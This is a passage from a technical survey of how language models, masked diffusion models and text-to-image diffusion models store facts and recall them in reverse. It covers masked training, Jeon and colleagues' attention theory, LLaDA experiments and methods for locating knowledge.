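The paraphrases kept the original order of the information and barely improved accuracy on the reverse questions about biographies. On the Wikipedia articles, paraphrases that changed the order raised the reverse score to 62.8%. Pan and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions, which inflates all the scores somewhat but can't explain gaps of this size.

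When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Training also failed when they hid nothing, because the model could simply copy the text. The benefit therefore comes from having to infer the hidden words from the visible ones. Their explanation is close to the lookup-table argument. With a masked copy, the model also uses the words after a name to predict it, so training changes how the model represents those words too. If they are right, masked copies supply the missing training for the reverse direction, and the model doesn't need to derive that direction from the forward one.

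### Three objectives and four datasets

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether such training leads to a more general kind of learning, called latent learning. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) defines this as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but may be useful later. For example, a model would show latent learning if it learned "A > B" and could then answer "B < ?" without having practised the path from B to A. Here ">" stands for a relation, "<" for its inverse and "?" for the missing name. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token prediction with masked language modelling and with Pan and colleagues' masked copies, where the model might see "? > B" followed by "A > B".

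The training text contained most facts in both orders, which should have taught the models that the relations were reversible. The remaining facts appeared only as "A > B", and the models were tested on completing "B <" with A.

The simplest dataset, Simple Reversal, came from Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues. It links 1,000 arbitrary entities by 20 relations and their inverses, giving 40,000 sequences. The researchers withheld the reverse of 200 facts and trained small transformers from scratch on the rest. A second dataset, Nonsense Entities, contains 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and 40% of its forward sentences also appear in reverse. The third, Fictional Celebrity, uses people invented by Berglund and colleagues. The fourth, Semantic Structure, is a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, in which "gruds" are a type of "abmes", as dogs are a type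 of mammal.

Next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reverse queries in all four datasets, and the two masking objectives did better. The table shows their accuracy on three of the datasets and the result of another experiment in which the researchers never hid the subject, A.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked copies | Subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
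| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models in the second and third rows differ in size, design and pretraining as well as objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The masked language model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while the model trained on masked copies was a version of Gemma-3 with 4 billion. Pan and colleagues' models scored between 90% and 97% on reverse questions about the same celebrities, at least twice Gemma's 45%, though their scoring gave credit for partly correct answers. Training on masked copies can evidently work very well, but not in every setting.

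### Hiding the subject

The last column of the table is the study's clearest evidence about what training must include. When subjects were never hidden, the models couldn't answer a single reverse query, even though they still had to predict hidden relations and attributes. With masked copies, the subject still counted towards the loss because the model had to write it in the complete text. But the model could copy the name from the masked copy, so it never had to work out A from B.

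On Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which of the three tokens they hid. With masked copies, every version that sometimes hid the subject gave some reverse accuracy. The masked language model succeeded consistently only in the version that hid both subjects and attributes, and hiding only the subject did not work reliably.

A related experiment produced the opposite failure. The researchers trained a masked language model on "A > B", masking the subject and the relation but never the attribute. Training it to predict A from B did not teach it the forward direction. It scored 0% on the query "A > ?", even though B had been visible at every training step.

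This fits the idea that each direction needs its own entry, but there may be a simpler explanation. If the researchers never hid the attribute in any fact, the model had no practice at filling the last position and might have failed regardless of what it had stored. The same doubt applies less strongly to the experiment that never hid the subject, because that model did learn to fill the last position in forward sentences. A more decisive version would hide the subject in every fact except the test facts. The model could then learn a general way to reverse facts, and a score of zero would mean that it couldn't apply this to a fact without practising that fact's reverse.

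Succeeding with the normal masking rules is also easier than it seems. When training hides A in "A > B", the model learns to produce A from B. To then answer "B < ?", which uses a different order and a different relation word, it mainly has to recognise that the two wordings are equivalent.

The models' answers do depend on the wording. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the successful models "B > ?", or in one dataset "glon are more dangerous than", to which A would be a false answer. The models never answered A, so they had learned more than that A and B belong together. The researchers accept that this could be called latent learning at the level of behaviour.

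### Distances and difference vectors

To study how the models stored these facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the MLPs' internal activity at the answer position, which is the last token of the query in an autoregressive model and the hidden token in a masked language model. If this activity acts as a memory key, similar activity for "A > ?" and "B < ?" would suggest that both queries use the same entry.

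The researchers calculated the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two queries in each layer, averaged it over 20 facts, and compared it with the distances to other facts. Under both objectives, the reverse query stayed far from the forward one. With masked copies, facts with the same subject were closer to each other. In the masked language model, the reverse query was about as far away as an unrelated fact. The researchers also used that model to compare the same sentence with and without its answer hidden. The distance between them indicates how close two versions of a single fact can be expected to get.

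Two states can be far apart and still have a regular connection, so the second test looked for a direction that means "reverse this fact". If $h$ is the activity at the answer position, the two kinds of difference vector are

$$\Delta_{rev} = h(A > B) - h(B < A), \qquad \Delta_2 = h(A > B) - h(\text{another fact})$$

The other fact had the same subject, the same relation or neither. A linear probe (logistic regression) then classified each vector as one of the two kinds. A score of about 50% would mean that the step from a fact to its reverse looks no different from a step to some other fact.

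With masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts or to facts with the same relation. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to facts about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues are inconsistent about which objective groups facts more strongly by subject. They name masked copies when describing the distances, but masked language modelling when discussing the results as a whole. But they found no special link between a fact and its reverse in either test, so they conclude that the models store two entries.

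They call this arrangement "symmetric encoding", meaning that the model encodes the reverse direction as an additional entry, not that it has one encoding for both directions. This is answer symmetry without state symmetry, as in the toy memory $p'f^T + f'p^T$.

### Shared storage with distant states

The two tests could give the same results for a model that stores each fact once. The states at the answer position must differ by the last layer in any case, because the two answers differ. The earlier variant of Ravfogel and colleagues' construction is an extreme case. It uses the code $v_{\text{Paris}}$ in France's embedding for both queries, but just before the output step, the two states are

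$$\text{forward: } (v_{\text{Paris}},\, 0,\, 0,\, 0) \qquad \text{reverse: } (0,\, v_{\text{Paris}},\, 0,\, 0)$$

These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1, about the same as for two unrelated facts. The distance test would therefore suggest two entries.

The probe would miss the connection too. The difference vector is $(v_{\text{Paris}}, -v_{\text{Paris}}, 0, 0)$ for France and $(v_{\text{Madrid}}, -v_{\text{Madrid}}, 0, 0)$ for Spain. Since the codes are different patterns of 1s and −1s, such vectors have no common direction, and a linear probe would do little better than chance. Yet swapping the first two blocks turns every forward state into the matching reverse state. Coda-Forno and colleagues caution that their test doesn't exclude a nonlinear mapping between the forward and reverse directions. The test can also miss a linear mapping, such as this swap, which is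 multiplication by a fixed matrix. The probe detects something closer to a constant shift, like the vector in Kim and colleagues' translational probe.

The choice of comparison facts also matters. Suppose $u$ marks a forward query, $w$ marks a reverse query, and $c$ and $c'$ represent two different facts, where all four are perpendicular unit vectors. The forward and reverse states for the first fact, $3u + c$ and $3w + c$, have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, even though they share all of $c$. A forward query about the other fact, $3u + c'$, has a similarity of 0.9 with the first forward state. If the comparison facts were all forward queries, the matching reverse query could therefore seem less related than a random fact. It would be fairer to compare it with reverse queries about other facts. Their similarity to the forward state would be 0, so the matching query would rank higher, but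 a difference this small might not show up reliably in an average over only 20 facts.

The probe's failure is also slightly puzzling. If the facts with the same relation were forward queries, only the reversals changed ">" to "<", and one might expect a linear probe to detect that. The probe may have had too few examples to learn from. The researchers could check this by testing whether the same probe can recognise a difference that the states are known to contain.

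The evidence for two entries therefore depends more on the experiments with hidden tokens than on the distances. Separate entries would also make sense if models represent an entity differently when reading it and when predicting it, as Wang and Sun suspect.

### A stronger test

A stronger test than measuring similarity would be to change one direction and check whether the other changes too. A researcher could train a model with masked copies until it answers both "A > ?" and "B < ?", then teach it "A > C" by ordinary next-token prediction, which gives no practice in the reverse direction. If the model stores a separate entry for each direction, "B < ?" should still give A, and "C < ?" should not. If both directions share one entry, A should become the answer to "C < ?" and no longer be the answer to "B < ?". Kim and colleagues' edits to the invented families followed this logic, but Coda-Forno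 and colleagues did not run such a test on their models.

A second option is to find and remove the hidden-state directions that a model needs to recall a fact forwards, then test whether it can still recall that fact in reverse. Reverse recall of other facts would be the control. If removal impairs reverse recall only for the same fact, forward and reverse recall share something specific to that fact.

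The subspace test described earlier, a form of activation patching, is another option, but a negative result could have several causes besides separate storage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a copied state may be incompatible with its new context and several redundant circuits may support the same behaviour. The book recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and patches from unrelated states.

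The queries in these tests should also vary in wording, because masked training may teach a model to recall A from B under one wording but not another. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if a model correctly answers two direct and two reverse questions, each worded differently.

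## Masked diffusion language models

An autoregressive model can practise predicting France from Paris if someone adds masked copies to its training text. A masked diffusion language model gets this practice from its ordinary training. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens of text. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it was broadly competitive with LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size.

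### How the model learns and writes

LLaDA is a transformer without a causal mask. For each training text, the training procedure draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. The model predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(x_i\,|\,\text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$. A text of $L$ tokens has $tL$ hidden ones on average, so dividing by $t$ stops heavily masked texts from dominating the loss. BERT's training hides a fixed share of the tokens, whereas LLaDA also learns from texts that are almost entirely hidden. It needs this skill to write, because it starts from a blank response.

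Suppose the response has eight positions and the model fills them in four steps. In the first step, it predicts all eight tokens, keeps the two it is most confident about and masks the other six again. It then predicts those six using the two kept tokens as context, keeps two more, and continues until no masks remain. The model can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before its beginning. Using more steps takes longer but can give better text.

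To teach LLaDA to follow instructions, Nie and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs. In this stage, they hid tokens only in the response.

### Completing poems in both directions

Nie and colleagues tested recall in both directions with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, a model had to write the next line (forward) or the previous one (reverse), without any fine-tuning for the task. The latest version of their paper gives these scores:

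| Model | Forward | Reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 51.8% | 45.6% | 6.2 |

LLaDA has by far the smallest gap, mostly because its forward score is low. It scored 11.3 points higher than GPT-4o on the previous line and 30.9 points lower on the next line. Nie and colleagues attribute the other two models' strong forward scores to much larger training sets and more computing power. They think LLaDA's scores are balanced because its training treats all tokens alike, with no preferred direction.

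These totals don't show how often LLaDA answered correctly in both directions for the same pair of lines. Since 51.8% and 45.6% add up to less than 100%, it could in principle never have done so. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues measure symmetry by dividing the number of pairs with both answers right by the number with at least one right. By this ratio, LLaDA's symmetry could be anywhere from 0% to 88%, while GPT-4o's must be between 17% and 41%. LLaDA is probably near the top of its range, because a model that has learned a poem well should be more likely to succeed from either line, but only scores for individual pairs could confirm this.

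The reverse task also differs from LLaDA's training. When training masks the earlier of two lines in a poem, the visible later line is to its right. In the test, the later line is in the question, to the left of where the model has to write the earlier one.

### Why hiding a name is not enough

Jeon and colleagues raise the same problem for facts. When training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to recover A from a B on its right. In the query "B is", followed by a blank, B is on the left. The two predictions are

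$$p(x_1 = A\,|\,x_3 = B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(x_3 = A\,|\,x_1 = B)$$

The training objective doesn't force a model that improves at one arrangement to improve at the other, since it could learn a separate rule for each. If training in one order helps with the reversed order, the cause must be how a transformer stores and uses what it learns.

To find the reason, Jeon and colleagues analysed a model with one attention layer and no MLP. When this model predicts the hidden token at position $i$, it gives the token at position $k$ an attention weight $\alpha_{i,k}$, and the weights add up to 1. Let $W_E$ be the embedding table, $W_V$ the value matrix and $W_U$ the output matrix, and let $e_{x_k}$ be a vector with a 1 for the token at position $k$ and 0 for every other token. The scores of all possible answers are

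$$z_i = W_U\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,W_VW_E\,e_{x_k} = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y e_{x_k}, \qquad Y = W_UW_VW_E$$

Multiplying $Y$ by $e_{x_k}$ picks out one column of $Y$. If B is at position $j$, it therefore adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for A. The entry $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored strength, which measures how much reading B supports the answer A. It doesn't depend on where B is. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ does, and it controls how much of the stored strength reaches the hidden position. (The token to predict comes first in $Y_{A,B}$, whereas in the table of Zhu and colleagues' one-layer model it came second.)

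This separation works only for some ways of encoding position. LLaDA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which affects the attention weights but not the value vectors. BERT instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding. That vector also passes through $W_V$, so B's contribution depends partly on its position.

Hiding A and training the model to recover it raises the stored strength. For the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A)$, Jeon and colleagues prove that

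$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{A,B}} \leq -\alpha_{i,j}\,[1-p(A)] < 0, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,B}} \geq \alpha_{i,j}\,p(C) > 0$$

for every other answer C. If B occurs only once, the first part of each statement is an equality. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises $Y_{A,B}$ and lowers the entries that link B to wrong answers. The reversed query then uses the same column of $Y$.

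### An example with "Power is Knowledge"

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the split with the sentence "Power is Knowledge". When the first word is masked during training, "Knowledge" is at position 3 and adds $\alpha_{1,3}Y_{P,K}$ to the score for "Power", where $P$ stands for "Power" and $K$ for "Knowledge". In the reversed query "Knowledge is [MASK]", it adds $\alpha_{3,1}Y_{P,K}$.

Suppose training has raised $Y_{P,K}$ to 20, and the attention weights are 0.6 in the trained order and 0.4 in the reversed one. "Power" then scores 12 in the trained order and 8 in the reversed one. If 999 other words score 0 and nothing else in the sentence contributes, the softmax gives "Power" a probability of 99.4% in the trained order and 74.9% in the reversed one. The model can answer the reversed query without having seen that order, but with less confidence.

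Hiding "Knowledge" instead makes "Power" the visible word, so the training step raises $Y_{K,P}$ and leaves $Y_{P,K}$ unchanged. An autoregressive model gets only this kind of step from the sentence, so its $Y_{P,K}$ stays at its initial value, as in the weight asymmetry theorem of Zhu and colleagues. Random masking produces both kinds of step.

The two entries don't have to be equal. With $Y_{P,K} = 20$ and $Y_{K,P} = 12$, each word would still be the top answer when the model reads the other. So a model can succeed in both directions with an asymmetric $Y$. It does so by learning two entries, in line with what Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded about masked training. The model reuses a single entry when the same answer has to appear on the other side of the same clue.

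### Attention to a word on the other side

A high stored strength is useless if the blank doesn't attend to B once B has changed sides. RoPE makes this possible but not certain. It divides the query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the two tokens. If $q$ is the query vector of the blank and $k$ the key vector of B, the attention scores with B at distance $\Delta$ to the right and to the left are

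$$S_{\text{right}} = q^TR(\Delta)\,k, \qquad S_{\text{left}} = q^TR(-\Delta)\,k$$

where $R$ is the rotation matrix. Jeon and colleagues prove that the correlation between these scores, averaged over $q$, is at least

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\text{Tr}\,R(2\Delta) = \frac{2}{D}\sum_{s=1}^{D/2}\cos(2\Delta\,\theta_s), \qquad \theta_s = 10000^{-2(s-1)/D}$$

for vectors of $D$ dimensions. For distances of up to 50 tokens, the bound never falls below 0.337 with 64 dimensions or 0.410 with 256. It stays positive because many pairs rotate slowly. With 64 dimensions, moving B from 50 tokens on the right to 50 on the left turns the slowest pair by only about 0.013 radians, so its part of the score hardly changes. The fastest pair turns by a full radian per token.

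The theorem requires strong assumptions. The query must be normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. Given the query, the key's coordinate pairs must be independent and have equal total variance. Within each pair, the key's principal components must be the query's direction and the direction perpendicular to it, with at least as much variance along the query as across it.

Jeon and colleagues measured nine trained one-layer models and found that the last condition held for only 55.5% to 57.0% of the pairs, depending on the length of the text. They also prove a weaker result in which the sign of the correlation depends on a weighted sum over the pairs, so some pairs can violate the condition. They caution that their measurements don't validate either set of assumptions. The correlations they observed in trained models, described below, are therefore better evidence than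 the theorem.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee that B receives enough attention. Subtracting 10 from every score on the left would leave the correlation at 1 but could reduce the attention on B to almost nothing. Other words also take attention away from B and may support other answers. In the trained one-layer models, however, B always received more attention than any other position in the reversed order. Its median weight was between 0.57 and 0.83 for texts of 10 to 30 tokens, where an even spread would have given it 0.10 or less.

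### What one training step does to the reversed query

Jeon and colleagues also calculated whether a step on the trained order lowers the loss in the reversed order. Let $p$ and $\alpha_B$ be the model's probabilities and its total attention to B in the trained order, and $p'$ and $\alpha'_B$ the same quantities in the reversed order. The answer is A in both. The inner product of the two gradients, for the column of $Y$ that belongs to B, is

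$$\alpha_B\,\alpha'_B\left[(1-p(A))(1-p'(A)) + \sum_{C\neq A}p(C)\,p'(C)\right] > 0$$

Every term is positive, so if a small enough step on this column improves one prediction, it also improves the other. A full training step also changes the attention weights, and the theorem doesn't cover those changes.

The formula also suggests why the transfer might remain incomplete. As $p(A)$ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 0, so once the model has learned the trained order, further training on it does little for the reversed one, even if $p'(A)$ is still low. In a simplified version with a single informative word, Jeon and colleagues prove that both probabilities approach 1 as training continues indefinitely, provided the model keeps attending to that word from the other side. The two probabilities need not rise at the same rate.

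### Letters in one order

To test the theory, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on strings that contained a lowercase letter, its capital somewhere to the right, and zeros elsewhere, such as "d0D" or "0dD". The diffusion models then had to recover the lowercase letter from a capital on either side, although the capital never came first in training. They also changed the position encoding while keeping everything else fixed.

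| Model | Length 10, trained order | Length 10, reversed | Length 20, trained order | Length 20, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion, position vectors | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Diffusion, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Diffusion, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) adds to each attention score a number that depends only on distance. The scores for B on the left and on the right therefore differ by a constant and correlate perfectly. Transfer was almost perfect with ALiBi. With RoPE, transfer was partial at every length tested, including 33.9% for strings of 30 tokens and 38.4% for strings of 40. The averages exclude one run that never learned the trained order.

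The ranking of the encodings fits the theory well. All three diffusion models had the same objective, so the objective can't account for the differences between them. The poor result with added position vectors is harder to interpret, because these vectors affect both the attention scores and the information that attention carries. The experiment doesn't show which effect caused the poor result.

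In the models with RoPE, attention scores for the two orders correlated strongly, and the gradients pointed in similar directions even when the team included all the model's parameters. The probability of the right letter in the reversed order rose during training, although the training data contained only the other order.

The strings have no relation words, so a model that ignores order would do perfectly. With real facts, such a model would make mistakes, because a high $Y_{\text{France},\text{Paris}}$ supports the answer "France" after both "Paris is the capital of" and "The capital of Paris is". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relations are inverses or avoids such false reversals. Real models evidently use the relation word as well, since the masked models of Coda-Forno and colleagues never gave the false answer to this kind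 of query.

### LLaDA and Dream

Jeon and colleagues looked for the same signs in LLaDA and in Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that started out as an autoregressive model. They fine-tuned both on parent-child pairs in one order. After learning "Alice's child is Bob", for example, a model should recover "Alice" both in that sentence and in "Bob's parent is [blank]". In both models, the attention scores for the two orders correlated positively and the gradients were aligned. The probability of the right name in the reversed order rose during training, though in LLaDA it stayed below the probability in the trained order. All these signs were somewhat weaker in Dream.

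The team also compared the accuracy of diffusion and autoregressive models after fine-tuning them on three sets of facts in one direction only. The table lists accuracy in the trained direction first and in the reverse direction second. T-REx is a collection of facts about many kinds of entities.

| Model | Parent to child | Child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 76.7% / 48.3% | 87.7% / 43.7% | 92.3% / 81.5% |
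| Dream 7B | 62.0% / 50.0% | 83.0% / 54.0% | 83.0% / 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.9% / 0.5% | 89.0% / 1.4% | 89.8% / 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 99.0% / 3.0% | 100.0% / 1.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

LLaMA-3.1 8B, another autoregressive model, scored between 2.8% and 15.9% in reverse on these facts. The diffusion models did far better in reverse, but still worse than in the trained direction. Jeon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Dream may have kept some left-to-right bias from its autoregressive initialization, which could explain its low reverse score on T-REx.

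The parents and children are real people, so the models may have known some of the reverse facts before fine-tuning. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain everything, because the probabilities rise, but part of the rise could come from learning what kind of answer the query requires. Comparing the right name with random names from the training set, as Berglund and colleagues did for GPT-3, would separate this effect from learning the facts. The theory also covers only a single layer, so signs of the same kind in a deep model are consistent with it but don't establish that it describes the main cause.

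### The reversal curse in diffusion models

In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) emphasise how much of the reversal curse remains. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 child-parent pairs in two stages. They first used statements such as "A's parent is B", showing each three times with random masking. They then trained the model to answer one question about each pair, "A's parent is whom?", over 50 passes. They repeated this with 1,697 pairs of companies and chief executives.

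The table shows LLaDA's accuracy on differently worded questions, before and after a remedy called DiffER. A is the child or company, and B is the parent or chief executive.

| Question | Direction | LLaDA | With DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | A to B | 92.00% | 97.75% |
| Whose child is A? | A to B | 24.45% | 28.08% |
| Whose parent is B? | B to A | 24.92% | 26.31% |
| Who is B's child? | B to A | 46.73% | 49.83% |
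| Who is A's CEO? | A to B | 83.74% | 90.87% |
| Whose company is A? | A to B | 77.78% | 83.21% |
| What is B CEO of? | B to A | 0.35% | 2.71% |
| What is B's company? | B to A | 0.29% | 2.89% |

He and colleagues propose three causes of the errors. The first is fragmented entities, where the model gets only part of a name right, as when it wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". They attribute about 27% of the errors to this. Diffusion carries this risk because a model that fills in several tokens in one step predicts each independently of the others. The second is uneven data, since each fact appears in the training text in only one direction. The third is missing relations, such as the absence of any statement in the text that "parent" and "child" are inverses.

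The evidence for these causes is mostly indirect. He and colleagues sorted the errors by what the model wrote. For example, they attributed answers that repeated the name in the question to uneven data, and answers that contained neither name to missing relations. Such errors could have other causes.

For families, the table also mixes the effect of direction with that of wording. "Whose child is A?" asks for the parent, just as in training, but LLaDA answered it correctly only half as often as the reverse question "Who is B's child?" The low reverse scores may therefore be due as much to unfamiliar wording as to direction. The results for companies are clearer. Rewording the question in the trained direction lowered the score by only six points, while reversing it lowered the score to almost zero.

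DiffER addresses each proposed cause separately. It masks all the tokens of a name together, adds reversed statements for 200 of the pairs, and trains the model to fill in the inverse relation for 200 pairs, as in "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's ____." Accuracy in the reverse direction improved only slightly. It rose by 3.1 points on "Who is B's child?", compared with 5.75 points in the trained direction, so the gap between the two widened. For Dream, reverse accuracy on the family facts rose from 21.28% to 23.73%.

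Some of this gain may come from seeing the answers in training rather than from a better ability to reverse facts. The 3.1-point rise corresponds to about 47 pairs, and the added training included the reverse form of 200 pairs. If the test included those 200, the model could have learned many of the extra answers directly. Direct exposure can't explain the whole gain, because hiding whole names raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.73% to 48.84% without any reversed statements. Training on inverse relations alone raised it to 49.17%, and training on reversed statements alone raised it to 47.79%.

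LLaDA scored 81.5% in reverse on T-REx but almost 0% on companies. The distinction between stored strength and attention may explain this gap. In the question-answering stage, He and colleagues hid only the answer and left the question visible, as in LLaDA's own instruction training. This stage makes up 50 of the 53 passes, and it trains the model to predict B from A but never A from B. In the one-layer theory, it would raise $Y_{B,A}$ and leave $Y_{A,B}$ unchanged, as autoregressive training does.

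Results from the opposite training order support this reading. After learning to answer "B is CEO of what?", LLaDA scored 88.04% on "What is B CEO of?" but only 0.24% on "Who is A's CEO?", although the first stage had stated the facts in that order. The family results fit less well because the explanation predicts a score below 46.73%, but LLaDA may have already known some of the celebrities. Repeating the question-answering stage while sometimes hiding the name in the question too would test the explanation directly. If reverse accuracy on companies rose sharply, the masking pattern would be a more likely cause than any of the three proposed.

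## Text-to-image diffusion models

Unlike masked diffusion language models, which restore hidden words, text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. A text-to-image model therefore recalls a subject's attributes by depicting them. In the prompt "a photo of the Eiffel Tower", the name is the subject, and the model has recalled its attributes, such as the iron lattice and the tapering shape, if they appear in the picture.

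Text-to-image diffusion models don't produce text, so they can't be tested with a reverse query, which would start from a picture and ask for the subject's name. Experiments on them can show where a model attaches attributes to a subject, but not whether it can recover the subject from those attributes.

### From prompt to picture

A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. An image network then predicts the noise in the current picture. In older models this network is a UNet, which processes the picture at several resolutions, and in many newer ones it is a transformer. Through cross-attention, each position in the picture attends to the prompt's tokens and adds the result to its own state.

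Training takes a picture $z_0$, usually in compressed form, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Training minimises $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$ over the parameters of the network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $c$ contains the text vectors. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at step $t$.

A researcher can still use such a model to label a picture by adding noise to the picture and checking which of several captions gives the smallest error in predicting that noise. But this takes a forward lookup, from caption to image, for every caption. The same method can answer multiple-choice questions using a memory that only works in one direction, with a forward lookup for each option.

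### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the layers where Stable Diffusion stores visual attributes. They generated each picture in three ways. The clean run used the normal prompt. The corrupted run added random noise to the embedding of the subject, such as "Van Gogh". The restored runs repeated the corrupted run, each with a single layer's activity copied from the clean run. They counted a layer as causal if restoring it made the picture match the caption again. They measured the match with CLIP-Score, which compares CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption, and tested captions about objects, styles, colours and actions.

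In the text encoder, which has 12 self-attention layers and 12 MLPs, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token restored the picture. Language models also enrich a subject at its last token, but mainly through their MLPs. By contrast, the image network's causal layers were spread across its 70 layers, and their locations depended on the attribute. Its first self-attention layer, for example, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions.

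The single state in the text encoder comes very early, just after the damaged embedding, so restoring it may only give the later layers the identity of the painter named in the prompt. The model could still store Van Gogh's style in the image network.

Basu and colleagues also edited this attention layer by changing its output matrix. For a single edit, their formula reduces to

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T}{\lambda + k^Tk}$$

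where $k$ is the layer's internal vector for the subject, $v$ is the output for the text that should replace it, and $\lambda$ limits the change. Like a ROME edit, this has a single SVD term. One edit updated the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The CLIP-Score of the pictures with the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit failed in the text encoder's later self-attention layers. These scores concern only the forward direction and, as with ROME, there is little reason to expect the edit to carry over to prompts that name Biden.

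### Localisation in later models

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single causal state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. SD-XL combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses the encoder from the T5 language model. The team concludes that the state arises only in models that use one CLIP encoder and no other, although these models also differ in other ways. Tracing the image network also gave inconsistent results, with about 5% of layers causal in SD-XL and no strongly causal layers in DeepFloyd.

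The team therefore developed another method, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers receive a prompt for an object in the style of a particular artist, while the selected layers receive one that mentions only a painting. If the artist's style disappears, the selected layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough to control each kind of attribute. In SD-XL, groups of three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough. DeepFloyd again differed, because the location depended on the prompt. The controlling layers started at the 6th for a picture of the British monarch and at the 12th for one of the US president.

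These offices and their holders are this work's closest examples to facts like the one linking France to Paris. But the replacement prompt for facts described the updated fact, so the model didn't have to recall it. The result identifies layers through which text can change who appears in the picture. LocoGen also searches only cross-attention layers, so it can't rule out storage elsewhere.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended this approach to three models whose image network is a transformer: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They first measured how much each text token adds to the picture in each block of layers. For text token $j$ and picture position $i$, the contribution is

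$$\Big\|\sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o\Big\|$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. The team averaged this over positions, prompts and random starting noise, then selected the blocks with the highest scores. To check the selection, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, replacing "the Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert".

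The tests covered artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and sensitive content such as nudity. SANA concentrated information about these subjects in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, the neutral prompt removed characters, places and celebrities more effectively than animals. The spread also varied within a category. Changing four blocks of PixArt-α removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12.

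The neutral prompt removes Batman's name, not a particular attribute such as his cape. The experiment therefore shows which blocks use the name, but those blocks could be passing on information that the text encoder has already added to the name.

### Components of cross-attention and image predictions

SVD gives a closer view of what cross-attention does with a name. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, multiplied each head's value and output matrices and took the SVD of the product. They treat the text vector $c$ as a row and multiply it by this matrix from the right, so here the $u_i$ are directions in the text and the $v_i$ are directions in the picture's hidden states. To find the components for Van Gogh's style, they compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". Component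 $i$ contributes

$$\sigma_i\,(c_{\text{style}} - c_{\text{base}})\,u_i$$

to the difference. The team ranked the components of all heads by the size of this number, then removed or amplified the highest-ranked ones.

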